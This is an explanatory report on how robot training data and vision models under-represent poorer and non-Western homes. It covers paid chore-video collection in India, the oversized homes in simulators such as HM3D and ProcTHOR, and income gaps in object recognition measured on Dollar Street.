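Sales can also affect the training data. When a remote operator steers a NEO through a chore, the session could serve as a demonstration for training. If 1X trains on such sessions, its newest data will come from households that can pay $20,000 for a robot. Those households aren't typical of the United States, so filming homes like theirs would also leave out many American homes.

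For a first product, then, it's reasonable to focus most of the final round of training on homes like the customers'. But that's a poor reason to leave other homes out of the much broader set of videos that a model learns from first, particularly when an hour of video can cost a third as much in India.

### From a country's homes to its footage

A company that films in India still won't get a cross-section of Indian homes, partly because people need suitable equipment. Micro1 sends out headgear to hold a camera, but many people use their own phones, and the New York Times reporters found people in Karur with iPhones strapped to their heads. Sending in hours of video is also harder on a slow or expensive connection.

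The home has to be suitable as well. Damen and colleagues asked their volunteers to be alone in the kitchen and to remove portraits, mirrors and anything else that could identify them. That would be much harder for a family of seven who cook, eat and sleep in one room than for a couple in a Bristol flat. The cameras can exclude people too. For *HD-EPIC* (2025), 41 hours of video from nine people's kitchens, participants wore recording glasses, so the researchers turned away anyone who needed ordinary glasses and couldn't wear contact lenses.

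Micro1's list of tasks includes cooking, cleaning, gardening and pet care, so a household with no garden or pets has less to record. The company also encourages people to experiment, and tells them to record anything they would want a robot to do. That might bring in chores that the company's staff in Palo Alto had not thought of, but it would probably also favour chores people dislike over those they enjoy or would never leave to a machine.

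The work must also be visible to the camera. The Chennai housewife's app sounds an alarm and announces "hands not detected" when her hands leave the frame. Grauman and colleagues note that a camera at eye level misses what people do close to their bodies. Some cooks in Tamil Nadu sit on the floor and push vegetables against an upright blade called an *aruvamanai*, with one foot on its base to keep it steady. Even if the camera captures both hands, a robot that learns only from hand movements will not learn that the foot steadies the blade.

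Finally, the company has to accept the video. Rajalingam told Yang that only about half of what contractors submit is usable. Yang doesn't give the reasons, but the Ego4D team in Bristol checked its footage for good lighting, among other things. If Objectways does the same, it will reject more video from dark kitchens.

Suppose that half of the submitted video comes from dark kitchens, and that the company accepts 30% of it, compared with 70% of the video from bright kitchens. The company would accept half of all the video, but dark kitchens would make up only 30% of the dataset. Pay could widen the gap, because Objectways pays only for usable footage. At $2.50 per accepted hour, a person with a dark kitchen would earn 75 cents for each hour of filming and a person with a bright one would earn $1.75, so the person with the dark kitchen would have less reason to continue.

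Details about the homes can also get lost before the video reaches a robot maker. Qanat Consulting Services, a subcontractor of Objectways in Andhra Pradesh, has 2,000 contributors and supplies about a dozen larger data companies. After a clip passes through two or three firms, the buyer may know that it shows an Indian kitchen but not whether the family owns a refrigerator that is out of shot.

### Staged chores and real habits

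Damen and colleagues argue that participants who follow instructions on camera go through the steps one after another, whereas people left to themselves wash a few dishes while something cooks, hunt for a utensil or change their minds halfway through. Their volunteers did this kind of thing because they were making their own dinner.

A robot can still learn a lot about movement from a staged chore. If someone cuts a mango for the camera, she probably holds the knife much as she always does, and a robot that copies her may get better at cutting mangoes. The video is much weaker evidence of the habits a robot needs to know to avoid a preference mismatch, such as how often her family eats mangoes, who normally cuts them, and whether she washes the knife at once or after the meal.

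The towels in Karur are an extreme case. A model can learn many ways to grasp a towel from 90 clips a day. The woman varies her position on purpose ("Today I sit here, tomorrow I stand there"), which should help a robot cope with different angles. But the clips don't show whether or how she folds towels at home.

Repeated behavior is also better evidence of a habit in the volunteers' videos than in the paid contractors'. If 20 of the 32 people in EPIC-KITCHENS rinsed their plates before stacking them, that would be some evidence of a habit, at least among volunteers in those four cities. Paid contractors who did so at the same rate might have been following the same instructions.

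Even unscripted footage can contain habits that researchers introduced. The nine people who filmed for *HD-EPIC* cooked whatever they liked, but the researchers asked them to weigh their ingredients on digital scales and log them in a nutrition app. A robot that copied them might learn to weigh ingredients every time it cooks.

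## What kinds of homes are in the simulators?

Most simulated homes are large by world standards, with separate rooms for cooking and sleeping and a kitchen built around counters. The buildings in three widely used collections of scans average roughly 2.5 to 4 times the floor area of a typical American home, although some are offices, churches or shops.

Developers can create simulated homes by scanning real buildings, modeling each room by hand, or writing a program that generates houses from rules. Scans show only buildings that someone with a scanner could get into. A hand-modeled kitchen reflects its designer's idea of a kitchen, and a program can only arrange the furniture it is given according to the rules its developers wrote.

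### Scanned buildings

Matterport sells a camera that turns on a tripod and records colour and depth. An operator sets it up every 2.5 metres or so through a building, and software joins the scans into a 3D model that a virtual robot can move through. The robot can't open a cupboard or pick up a cup, because the model is one fixed surface, so researchers use these scans mainly to teach robots to find their way.

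*Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) describes 90 buildings, mostly homes, with an average floor area of 517 square metres, the size of a very large house. *MINOS* (Savva, Chang and colleagues, 2017), a navigation simulator that uses the same buildings, puts the average at 560 square metres and 24.5 rooms, counting hallways and bathrooms.

*Gibson Env* (Xia, Zamir and colleagues, 2018) reports 211,000 square metres across 572 buildings, or about 369 per building. The collection includes hospitals and stadiums as well as houses, and a few stadiums could raise the average a lot. Habitat-Matterport 3D (HM3D) is larger, with 1,000 buildings. The survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (Ieong and Tang, 2025) gives HM3D's total floor area as 365,420 square metres, or about 365 per building. HM3D also includes restaurants, gyms and a nightclub.

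The table sets these averages beside approximate official figures for real homes. The South African figure is a minimum standard rather than an average.

| Collection or country | Floor area | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Matterport3D | 517 to 560 m² | Average of 90 buildings, mostly homes |
| Gibson | 369 m² | Average of 572 buildings of many kinds |
| HM3D | 365 m² | Average of 1,000 buildings, including some shops and offices |
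| United States | About 140 m² | Median home |
| India | About 40 to 50 m² | Average home |
| South Africa | 40 m² | Minimum for a standard state-subsidised house |

The HM3D figure may be too high. Its makers drew a convex outline around all the places a virtual robot could reach on each floor and measured the area inside, which counts space in the missing corner of an L-shaped house as floor. Matterport3D's buildings average 1,131 square metres by that method, about twice what Chang and colleagues report.

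A stricter measure counts only the open floor that a narrow virtual robot can reach, excluding space taken up by furniture. HM3D buildings average 112.5 square metres of reachable floor, still more than twice the entire floor area of an average Indian home. The smallest building in HM3D covers 49 square metres, so an average Indian home would be among the smallest in the collection.

### Whose buildings were scanned?

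Matterport wrote to its customers asking them to donate scans for research. Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues write in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)* that this limited donors to building owners who lived where Matterport sold its camera, could afford its price of about $3,000, and had internet access to upload the scans. They warn that software developed on the scans might work in only some of the world's buildings.

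The scans come from 38 countries, which sounds broad but says little about each country's share. They cover 181 states, provinces and similar regions, of which 43 are American states. If each region supplied at least one scan, the United States has at least 43 of the 1,000 scans and other countries have at least 138. With 4.2% of the world's people, its representation ratio is then somewhere between these two values:

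(43 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.042 ≈ 1 and (862 ÷ 1,000) ÷ 0.042 ≈ 21

The count of countries and regions could be the same whether the American share was proportionate or about 20 times too large. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also chart the scans by country, but only for 30 of the 38, because some scans lack the data.

Volunteers then rated the candidate scans from 1 to 5, looking for realistic, dense furnishing and objects that a person might use. The team rejected scans with people in them, many closed doors or lighting that had interfered with the camera. These standards are sensible for a navigation dataset, but a home with little furniture would score badly on density even if it is typical of its area. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may have changed the mix of buildings, though they were referring to surface materials and lighting.

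### Rooms designed by hand

To do chores, a robot needs objects it can move or operate. AI2-THOR, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, lets a virtual robot open a microwave or switch on a lamp. Ieong and Tang count 120 manually designed rooms in its original set and 89 apartment-style scenes in a later set, RoboTHOR.

Hand-designed homes can be as roomy as scanned ones. Savva and colleagues chose 500 houses from SUNCG, a large collection of synthetic houses. The rooms in these houses average 42 square metres, about the size of a whole Indian home, although the set includes a few offices and restaurants.

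Alibaba's 3D-FRONT contains nearly 19,000 rooms based on the work of professional interior designers in China. People who hire an interior designer are unlikely to be poor, whether they live in China or the United States.

RoboCasa, from the University of Texas at Austin and Nvidia, concentrates on kitchens. It combines ten floor plans, ranging from small apartments to expensive houses, with twelve styles of decoration to make 120 kitchens. The styles differ in their cabinet doors and worktops, but all are for kitchens where people cook standing at a counter. Its successor, RoboCasa365, has about 2,500 kitchens.

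### Houses generated from rules

*ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that builds houses for AI2-THOR. The program picks one of 16 lists of rooms, such as a bedroom, bathroom, kitchen and living room. It draws an outline, divides it into those rooms and adds doors and lights. Then it furnishes the house from a library of 1,633 objects, following rules about what goes where. It generated 10,000 houses in an hour on one workstation.

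Deitke and colleagues describe Gibson and HM3D as "biased towards large houses", and the houses their own program generates have between one and ten rooms. The one-room houses don't resemble homes where a family lives in one room, because the program gives every room a single type. A one-room house can be just a kitchen or a bathroom, with nowhere to sleep.

The program also enlarges each floor plan by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 to give the robot space to move. If that factor applies to both length and width, the floor area grows by between 2.6 and 4.8 times. Ignoring the pieces that the program cuts from its corners, a four-room house would grow from about 36 square metres to roughly 130, which is close to the American median.

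Several smaller choices also point to the west coast of the United States, where the team works. The team based the minimum and average ceiling heights on American apartments, and the views through the windows are photographs of Seattle and San Francisco. Painted walls come in 40 popular colours, which leave out "unrealistic colors such as bright green or yellow", although many families in India and Mexico have walls in those colours.

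The rules for placing objects probably affect a robot's training more than paint does. The program never puts a mug or a fork directly on the floor, and it often groups a dining table with four chairs. These rules stop the program from scattering cutlery around the house, but they also mean that a robot trained in these homes never sees a meal laid out on a floor mat.

More recent generators use language models, which could in principle draw on descriptions of homes from anywhere. In *Spatial Foundry*, Lin and Song (2026) had GPT-6 draw floor plans from American residential design guidance, including the International Residential Code, a model building code used mainly in the United States. People checked that doors opened, passages were clear and stairs led somewhere. Software then furnished the plans, producing 5,280 configurations, some of which share a floor plan and differ only in their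 contents.

Lin and Song call the result US-style, which makes it easier to judge than a collection described only as diverse. The code also gives the model clear rules for features such as stairs and openings. Equivalent written rules would be harder to find for homes that families build themselves and extend a room at a time.

### What the kitchens have and what they lack

The kitchens in these simulators have a lot in common. ProcTHOR's houses contain refrigerators and countertops. Spatial Foundry arranges counters along one wall or two facing walls, in an L or a U, or with an island or peninsula. It puts a pantry near the kitchen and groups the kitchen with bathrooms and laundry areas. RoboCasa's kitchens have fitted cabinets, a sink with a tap, and appliances such as ovens, microwaves, dishwashers and coffee machines.

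Other common arrangements are missing from the fixtures and layouts that these teams describe:

- Many families cook on a charcoal burner, a clay stove or a single gas ring at floor level. A robot would have to reach down to a hot pan with no counter beside it to put things on.
- Where the tap runs for an hour a day, or there is no tap, people keep water in drums and jars. Washing a cup then means scooping out a little water without dirtying the rest.
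- In a one-room home, people may roll up the bedding in the morning and eat in the same place. What the room is for depends on the time of day, while ProcTHOR gives each room one type for good.

The first two would mainly cause performance mismatches, since the robot would lack practice at the movements. The third could also cause a preference mismatch. A robot that has learned that bedding belongs in a bedroom might unroll it at noon where the family is about to eat.

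Some of these gaps would be fairly easy to fill. *ProcTHOR* generated classrooms and libraries from a few lines of specification, and *SPOC* (2023), which trained a robot in ProcTHOR-style houses, added many objects from Objaverse, a public library of 3D models. To add a clay stove, developers would have to find or build a model of one, label its size and which way up it goes, and write a rule that allows it on the floor. Simulating the fire or water moving in a jar would be much harder. The developers would also need advice from people who cook on such stoves, or they might produce a floor-level kitchen that no family would use.

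### How much simulated homes affect current robots

Simulated homes can supply nearly all the training for robots that learn to find their way around. *SPOC* generated 191,568 houses from 14 layouts, about 13,700 per layout, and used five-sixths of them for training. The robot then worked in real buildings after learning in simulation, so simulated homes don't have to match real ones closely to be useful.

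A bias towards large houses may help robots learn to navigate, because large houses are harder. In Savva and colleagues' tests, the best method reached its target in 38% of trials in Matterport3D buildings with up to 10 rooms and 20% in those with up to 24. Later methods do far better. A robot that can find its way across a mansion should also be able to find its way across a two-room flat, but it may not fit between the furniture. The virtual robot in those tests was 20 centimetres wide. A wheeled robot with two arms is much wider, and in a crowded room its main difficulty may be getting through the gap between the bed and the stove.

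VLAs depend much less on simulated houses. Most of the π0.5 team's robot data came from real robots. The Qwen team's own simulated data made up only 3.7% of its mix and showed only tabletop scenes. Navigation data made up at most another 7.6%. Researchers often record navigation data in scanned buildings, so some of it may show the large houses in Matterport3D or HM3D. For these models, the homes in robot demonstrations and first-person video probably matter more than the simulated ones.

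Simulators can still influence such a model through testing. Trying each new version in real homes is slow, so developers often compare versions in RoboCasa or BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities. Suppose one version is slightly better at cooking at counters and another is much better at cooking on the floor. If every test kitchen has counters, the first will score higher, and developers will have no reason to keep the second.

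## How much worse do vision models recognise objects in poorer homes, and why?

Vision models name household objects less accurately in poor homes than in rich ones. In the main studies, the gap ranges from about 10 to 40 percentage points, depending on the models and how researchers scored them. Many things in poorer homes look unlike the pictures the models learned from, but some of the gap also comes from questionable labels on the test photographs.

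All of these results come from tests on photographs, not robots, though some of the models are the kind of vision encoder that VLAs use.

### Photographs from 404 homes

Most of the evidence comes from Dollar Street, a project that the Swedish foundation Gapminder set up to show how people live at different incomes. Its photographs date from 2014 onwards, according to the *Dollar Street Dataset* supplementary materials (2022). Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues prepared them for machine learning in *The Dollar Street Dataset* (2022). Their version has 38,479 pictures covering 289 topics, mostly household items, from 404 homes in 63 countries.

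Gapminder used population and health surveys to decide what kinds of family to look for. Paid and volunteer photographers then approached families, often with a local helper who asked about income and spending. They spent up to a day in each home photographing things such as the stove, beds and toothbrushes. Families received no money, though a photographer could offer a small gift such as a family portrait. Some homes had no internet access, so their owners were unlikely to have put pictures of them online.

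The income figures are estimates of consumption. Gapminder adds up what a household consumes in a month, including any food it grows, and divides the total among the adults, with an allowance for children. It then adjusts for purchasing power. The figures range from $27 to $19,671 a month, with a median of $685. A figure of $50 a month is about $1.64 a day for each adult.

Dollar Street samples countries out of proportion to their populations. India supplied 4,704 photographs and Canada 45. Colombia supplied about 6% of the total, roughly nine times its share of the world's people. Average accuracy on the dataset is therefore a poor estimate of accuracy across the world's homes. The dataset is much better suited to comparing rich homes with poor ones, because about a quarter of its photographs come from households living on $200 a month or less.

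Gapminder tagged each photograph by function, so if a family cleans its teeth without a toothbrush, a picture of a hand can carry the tag "toothbrush". That makes sense on a website about how people live, but researchers who use the tags to score a model can mark it wrong for recognising a hand.

### The first tests

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested five object-recognition cloud services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and one system trained on public data. The tests, run in February 2019, used 20,455 photographs of 117 kinds of item from an earlier version of Dollar Street that covered 264 homes. Each system gave its five best guesses for each photograph, and human raters decided whether any of them matched the label.

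Accuracy was about 10 points lower in homes with incomes below $50 a month than in homes with incomes above $3,500. It was also about 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States. The Somali result is probably based on very few pictures, since even the larger 2022 dataset has only 52 from Somalia.

One of the photographs shows soap in a Nepalese household living on $288 a month. All six systems labelled it food, and their other labels included cheese, bread and spam. For soap in a British household living on $1,890 a month, several systems listed a sink or a tap, and IBM's listed a soap dispenser. The British photograph also showed the bathroom around the soap, which provided clues to what it was.

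Poor homes are more common in poor countries, so the income gap and the country gap could have the same cause. To separate them, DeVries and colleagues repeated the income comparison on 2,221 photographs from India alone. Accuracy still tended to rise with income, which suggests that a family's income matters as well as its country.

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues found a much larger gap in 2022. They matched 96 of the Dollar Street topics to categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and tested seven models already trained on those categories. Given five guesses per image, the models averaged 18.0% accuracy in the poorest quarter, 34.1% and 44.7% in the middle two, and 57.4% in the richest.

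That 39-point gap is about four times the one from 2019, even though the poorest group now included homes with up to $200 a month. Scoring probably explains much of the difference, because in 2019 a person could accept a guess that was close enough, while in 2022 the guess had to be the ImageNet category that the researchers had matched to the topic.

The researchers then retrained one of the models, a ResNet, on Dollar Street, with no home appearing in both the training and the test pictures. Accuracy rose to an average of 75.0% and was similar in all four income groups. MLCommons, the non-profit that hosts the dataset, reports at least 70% accuracy in every group.

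So a fairly ordinary model could learn to name objects in poor homes when it was trained on pictures of them. But the retraining also taught it how Dollar Street uses its labels. Accuracy in the richest quarter rose too, from an average of 57.4% for the original models to at least 70%, and that rise is unlikely to come mainly from learning unfamiliar objects. Some of the gain in poor homes must also come from learning the labels.

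### Rooms in richer and poorer places

A robot also has to recognise what kind of room it is in. In *Digital divides in scene recognition*, Greene, Josyula and colleagues (2024) tested models on about 1,200 Dollar Street pictures of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. One of the models was GPT-4V, which the DROID team had used to sort its scenes. Greene and colleagues put countries into four groups by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. GPT-4V named 43% of rooms correctly in the least developed group, 56% and 79% in the next two, and 91% in the most developed.

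GPT-4V was also vaguer about rooms in poorer countries. It gave an answer such as "room" or "dwelling" for 37% of the pictures from the least developed countries and 5% from the most developed. If all these vague answers were counted as errors, about 20% of answers in the first group and 4% in the second were specific but wrong. A vague answer is usually a safer mistake than a wrong one. Older networks made worse mistakes. Their five best guesses included "slum", "jail cell", "junkyard" or a similar term for 27% of the pictures.

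Once the researchers took family income into account, a country's level of development no longer made a significant difference to GPT-4V's accuracy. Results on photographs from the rental website Airbnb fit that pattern. On about 1,000 labelled pictures from 12 countries, GPT-4V scored 79% in the least developed group of countries and 82% in the most developed, a difference that could be due to chance. Airbnb photographs leave out many of the poorest homes, because hosts everywhere choose and tidy rooms for paying guests, and families who share a single room have none to rent out.

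Greene and colleagues also collected nearly 800,000 Airbnb pictures from counties across the United States and labelled about 1,000 of them. GPT-4V's accuracy was 80% in lower-income counties and 91% in higher-income ones, so it made about twice as many errors in the poorer places. The older networks showed the same pattern. Models trained only on American homes could therefore still work much worse for some Americans than for others.

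The incomes are for counties rather than individual hosts, so a holiday cottage in a poor county may have a rich owner. Airbnb also lists few of the homes where a county's poorest people live. The gap between rich and poor American households could therefore well be larger than 11 points.

### What makes the photographs hard?

Researchers at Meta looked for features that the misread photographs had in common. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, concentrated on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned from 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. To name an object, it compares the picture with every name on a list and picks the best matches:

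best name = the name *c* with the largest value of x · t(c)

Here x is the list of numbers for the picture, t(c) is the list for the name, and the dot stands for the measure of similarity. CLIP can use new names without retraining.

Gustafson and colleagues report that CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7% from high to low incomes. Their chart shows a larger fall, from 93% in high-income homes to 83% in middle-income homes and 62% in low-income homes, with five guesses allowed. Models with quite different designs had similar drops. Image resolution and the number of training pictures in each category explained almost none of the errors.

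The team then had 12 annotators in Indonesia compare about 14,000 photographs with three typical pictures of the same kind of object. For each photograph, the annotators marked which of 16 factors made it different, such as colour, shape, background or something blocking the view. The researchers measured how strongly each factor went with mistakes:

error ratio = (P(factor | model errors) − P(factor)) ÷ P(factor)

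If annotators marked texture in 10% of all photographs and in 27% of those the model got wrong, the error ratio would be (0.27 − 0.10) ÷ 0.10 = 1.7. A ratio of 0 means the factor is as common among the errors as it is among all photographs.

In low-income homes, CLIP's ratio was 1.7 for texture, 1.2 for objects partly hidden from view and 0.9 for dark lighting. In high-income homes, the main problem was objects that looked small in the picture. For African sofas, the texture ratio was 7.2, perhaps because a bare wooden bench and a padded sofa have such different surfaces. The widest gaps were mostly in kitchens and bathrooms, where accuracy on some items that a household robot would spend much of its time around, such as dish racks and sinks, differed by more than 50 points between income groups.

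Gustafson and colleagues point out that these are associations. They are also harder to interpret because the researchers chose as typical the pictures that an existing model had identified correctly with the most confidence. If most of those pictures show richer homes, a mark for texture may partly mean that an object doesn't look like the ones the model could already recognise.

The team tested one remedy, a ResNet trained to rely less on texture. It scored 29.3% on low-income photographs marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for the standard version. But annotators marked texture in only 10.2% of low-income photographs, so the 4.1-point gain adds about 0.4 points to accuracy across all of them. Texture alone therefore can't account for much of the gap.

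### Pictures that never reach the training data

The objects in poor homes look unfamiliar to a model partly because engineers discard many pictures of them before training. A common step is to keep only pictures with English captions. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured its effect on SigLIP, a family of vision encoders from Google that works much like CLIP. During training, SigLIP compares each picture in a batch with every caption in the batch, and each comparison has this cost:

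cost = log(1 + exp(z · (b − t · s)))

Here *s* is the similarity between picture and caption, and *t* and *b* are numbers that the model also learns. When a picture is paired with its own caption, *z* is 1, and the loss falls as the two become more similar. When it is paired with another picture's caption, *z* is −1, and the loss falls as they become less similar. If a Kenyan cook captions a photograph of a charcoal burner in Swahili, the English filter removes the pair before training.

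Pouget and colleagues trained one set of models on English captions only and another on captions from around the world, machine-translated into English. Each model trained on 10 billion pictures. With one guess per picture, the English-only models scored 29.9% for households living on $200 a month or less and 62.4% for those living on $1,998 or more, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for the models trained on translated captions.

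The English filter therefore accounted for about a sixth of the gap in these models. Dropping it raised average accuracy on Dollar Street only from 48.5% to 50.0%, because accuracy rose in Africa and South America but fell in Europe and North America. Accuracy on ImageNet, which is mostly Western, fell by about two points, so an engineer who checks only ImageNet would conclude that the English filter improves the model.

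The order of training also mattered. Models trained first on worldwide data and then on English data could match the English-only models on ImageNet and still do better at recognising landmarks around the world. The reverse order gave a poorer trade-off between the two tasks.

Some developers now include other languages in their training data. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP's successor on pictures and captions from the web, 90% from English pages and 10% from pages in other languages.

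Many teams also use CLIP to filter web data, keeping only pictures that score as a good match for their captions. This can remove pictures of poorer homes even when the captions are accurate. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) measured how well CLIP matched Dollar Street photographs to their labels. The median score was 0.229 for homes living on $100 a month or less. It rose to 0.260 for those on $800 to $1,600, and changed little above that.

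Suppose a team keeps only image-text pairs with a CLIP score above 0.25. If web pictures behaved like those in Dollar Street, the filter would discard more than half of the pictures from homes at or below $100 a month and keep more than half of those from homes above $800. The remaining data would include even fewer poor homes than CLIP's mistakes already implied, and a new model trained on it might then be used to filter data for the next one.

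More data helps only a little. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained encoders on sets of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pictures, without filtering for language or quality. They kept computing constant, so a model with fewer pictures saw each one more often. On Dollar Street, the error rate fell from 50.0% with 1 billion pictures to 48.6% with 10 billion and 47.4% with 100 billion.

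The same models improved much more at guessing which country a Dollar Street photograph came from, with errors falling from 64.6% to 53.7%. So the larger datasets taught the models more about how homes differ around the world, but this barely helped them name the objects. One possible explanation is that many of the object names are wrong.

### When a clay pot counts as a refrigerator

DeVries and colleagues noticed that pictures labelled "refrigerator" in poorer homes may show pots and pans used to keep things cool, because Gapminder tagged photographs by function. A model that correctly calls one of these a pot is marked wrong. Families without the usual object are mostly poor, so these labels could create an income gap in measured accuracy even for a model that identified every object correctly.

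In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a photograph's label doesn't match the object in it. One AI model described each photograph, another picked out the object that served the stated purpose, and GPT-4o compared that object with the original label. On average, 38.25% of the labels in a topic didn't match. A "bed" might be a straw mat, and the "toothpaste" in one home in Malawi living on $84 a month was charcoal.

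That figure could easily be too high. The first model may have misdescribed some photographs, particularly those from poor homes, where vision models make more mistakes. The method may also count a straw mat as a mismatch for "bed", although many people would call a mat someone sleeps on a bed.

Gustafson and colleagues had annotators in Indonesia examine photographs, and the annotators disputed the labels on 2,476 of them, or 18.1%. To check whether the disputes reflected local ideas about what counts as a sofa, the researchers showed the disputed photographs to 79 more people in six countries. People from the same region as the photograph rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere.

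The researchers concluded that regional differences in how people understand the labels matter little, which seems right for the disputed photographs. But that doesn't make the labels correct, since people from the photograph's own region still rejected about half of them. An earlier version of the study, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), reports disagreement of 88.4% for toilet paper and 83.5% for refrigerators, but only 19.8% for cooking pots.

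If people dispute 18.1% of the labels and a second person rejects about half of those, roughly 9% of all the labels are doubtful. Their effect on the income gap depends on which homes they come from. If they are spread evenly across incomes, they lower everyone's scores and explain little of the gap. If they are all in low-income homes, which supply about 18% of Dollar Street's photographs, half of the labels in those homes are doubtful. That would be enough to produce a gap of 30 points even if the models recognised objects equally well at every income. The real distribution must lean towards poor homes, because richer families usually own the object in the label, but nobody has published a count by income in these studies.

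Nwatu and colleagues tested the objection more directly by changing the labels. Instead of "bed", they gave CLIP a description such as "an object that provides a place to sleep". For a topic with 100 photographs, they took the 100 pictures CLIP matched best to the description and counted how many belonged to the topic. The gap between richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 points with CLIP and 11 points with SigLIP 2.

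Overall accuracy fell with these descriptions, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the model got worse in rich homes. When asked for objects that clean dishes, for example, CLIP found crockery and cutlery. Labels that combined an object's name with its function, such as "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", worked better. With them, CLIP found many more of the right pictures from poorer homes and slightly fewer from richer ones. This is stronger evidence that wording was part of the problem, since the model and the photographs stayed the same.

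Labels can't explain all of the errors, though. All six systems mistook soap in Nepal for food, even though the label "soap" fits it. GPT-4V also made more mistakes in poor American counties, where the label "kitchen" still fits whatever the family uses to keep its milk cool.

### Why accuracy is 92% on one test and 50% on another

Vision models do far better on GeoDE, another set of household and everyday objects from around the world, than on Dollar Street. The English-only models that Pouget and colleagues trained scored 91.8% on GeoDE and 48.5% on Dollar Street. Either score alone could give a misleading impression of how well vision models recognise such objects.

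Much of the difference comes from how researchers built the two tests. GeoDE has 61,940 hand-checked photographs in 40 categories. For Dollar Street, researchers usually use the 96 topics that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched to ImageNet categories, partly with software that looks for similar names. Those categories overlap, so a model can give a sensible answer and still be marked wrong.

GeoDE also leaves out many of the hardest objects. Nwatu and colleagues listed 100 household objects that appear rarely in Dollar Street's photographs, such as calabashes and earthen pots. None of them is among GeoDE's 40 categories. Only five are among Dollar Street's topics, but they do appear in its photographs under labels such as "refrigerator". GeoDE probably also has few pictures from the poorest homes, because it was crowdsourced and contributors needed a camera and a way to send in their pictures.

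Wang and colleagues' forecasts also suggest that the Dollar Street test itself limits scores. They fitted their results to a curve that researchers often use for how errors fall as training grows:

error = α · x^(−c) + ε

Here *x* is the amount of training, α and *c* describe how quickly errors fall, and ε is the error rate that the model approaches as training continues. For the model trained on 100 billion pictures, ε was 44.1% on Dollar Street and 3.5% on GeoDE. If the curve is right, more training of the same kind would not raise the model's accuracy on Dollar Street much above 56%. This limit could arise because many of the labels are impossible to guess from the picture, although objects that hardly ever appear on the web could have a similar effect.

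Neither 92% nor 50% is a good estimate of how often a model would recognise things in a particular home. The gap between rich and poor homes on the same test is more informative, because overlapping categories should affect both groups. GeoDE's results don't show that gap, because researchers divide them by region rather than income.

### Has the gap shrunk?

The table brings together the main results. The tests differ too much for the last column to show a trend from top to bottom.

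| Study | Models and scoring | Poorer group | Richer group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues, 2019 | Six systems, five guesses, human raters | Below $50 a month | Above $3,500 a month | About 10 |
| Gaviria Rojas and colleagues, 2022 | Seven models, five guesses | 18.0% up to $200 | 57.4% from $1,998 | 39.4 |
| Gustafson and colleagues, 2023 | CLIP, five guesses | 62% at low incomes | 93% at high incomes | 31 in the chart |
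| Pouget and colleagues, 2024 | SigLIP, English captions, one guess | 29.9% up to $200 | 62.4% from $1,998 | 32.5 |
| Pouget and colleagues, 2024 | SigLIP, translated captions, one guess | Up to $200 | From $1,998 | 27.4 |
| Greene and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4V, naming rooms | 43% in the least developed countries | 91% in the most developed | 48 |
| Tschannen and colleagues, 2025 | SigLIP 2 | Lowest-scoring income group | Highest-scoring income group | Roughly 28 to 33 |

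The second and fourth rows are the easiest to compare because they use the same 96 topics and income groups. The SigLIP models were allowed one guess and the older models five, yet the SigLIP models did about 12 points better in the poorest homes and 5 points better in the richest. This comparison is loose because the lists of names that the models chose from may have differed.

Progress on the encoders since then looks slow. The gap is slightly smaller for SigLIP 2 than for the original SigLIP, but it is still around 30 points, even though the developers filtered the training data to reduce bias. Wang and colleagues report that training on a hundred billion pictures also made errors more even across groups. Doubtful labels make it hard to know how much of the remaining gap a better model could close.

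These results are less informative about the best multimodal models of late 2026, which can describe a scene and reason about it in addition to matching it to a name. GPT-4V came out in 2023, and its successors are far more capable. A current model might work out that a damp clay pot of milk in the shade keeps the milk cool. A test that accepted only "refrigerator" would still mark "clay pot" as wrong, so a fair comparison would need people to judge the answers, as they did in 2019.

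It would also need new photographs, because Dollar Street's pictures and labels have been online for years and a recent model may have been trained on both. Wang and colleagues removed copies of test pictures from their training data, but outsiders can't confirm that every company does the same. A model that has memorised the label "toothpaste" for the Malawian family's charcoal would score well on that picture but might still not recognise charcoal beside a neighbour's sink.

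## Does training in more varied homes help robots in new ones?

Robots trained in more places usually do better in places they have never seen. In several experiments, this was true even when the total amount of training data stayed the same. But most of the new places were fairly similar to the ones used in training, and none of these experiments compared homes by income or country.

### Home data against laboratory data

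*Robot Learning in Homes* (Gupta, Murali and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic attempt to collect a large set of robot grasps in people's homes. The researchers built robots for under $3,000 each by mounting a small arm on a wheeled base, and took them to six homes. They scattered objects on the floor, and the robots drove within a two-metre-wide area, trying to pick things up at random angles. A model trained on about 28,000 of these attempts learned to predict which grasps would succeed. The robots learned by trial and error rather than by imitation.

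The team then tested the model in three Airbnb homes with 20 new objects, making 240 attempts in all. The model picked up the object 62% of the time, compared with 18% for a model trained on laboratory data.

That 44-point gap overstates the benefit of home data, because the laboratory data came from a different robot, the more accurate and more expensive Baxter. Switching robots can greatly lower the success rate by itself. When the researchers ran the Baxter-trained model on a third type of robot in their own laboratory, it succeeded in only one of 80 attempts.

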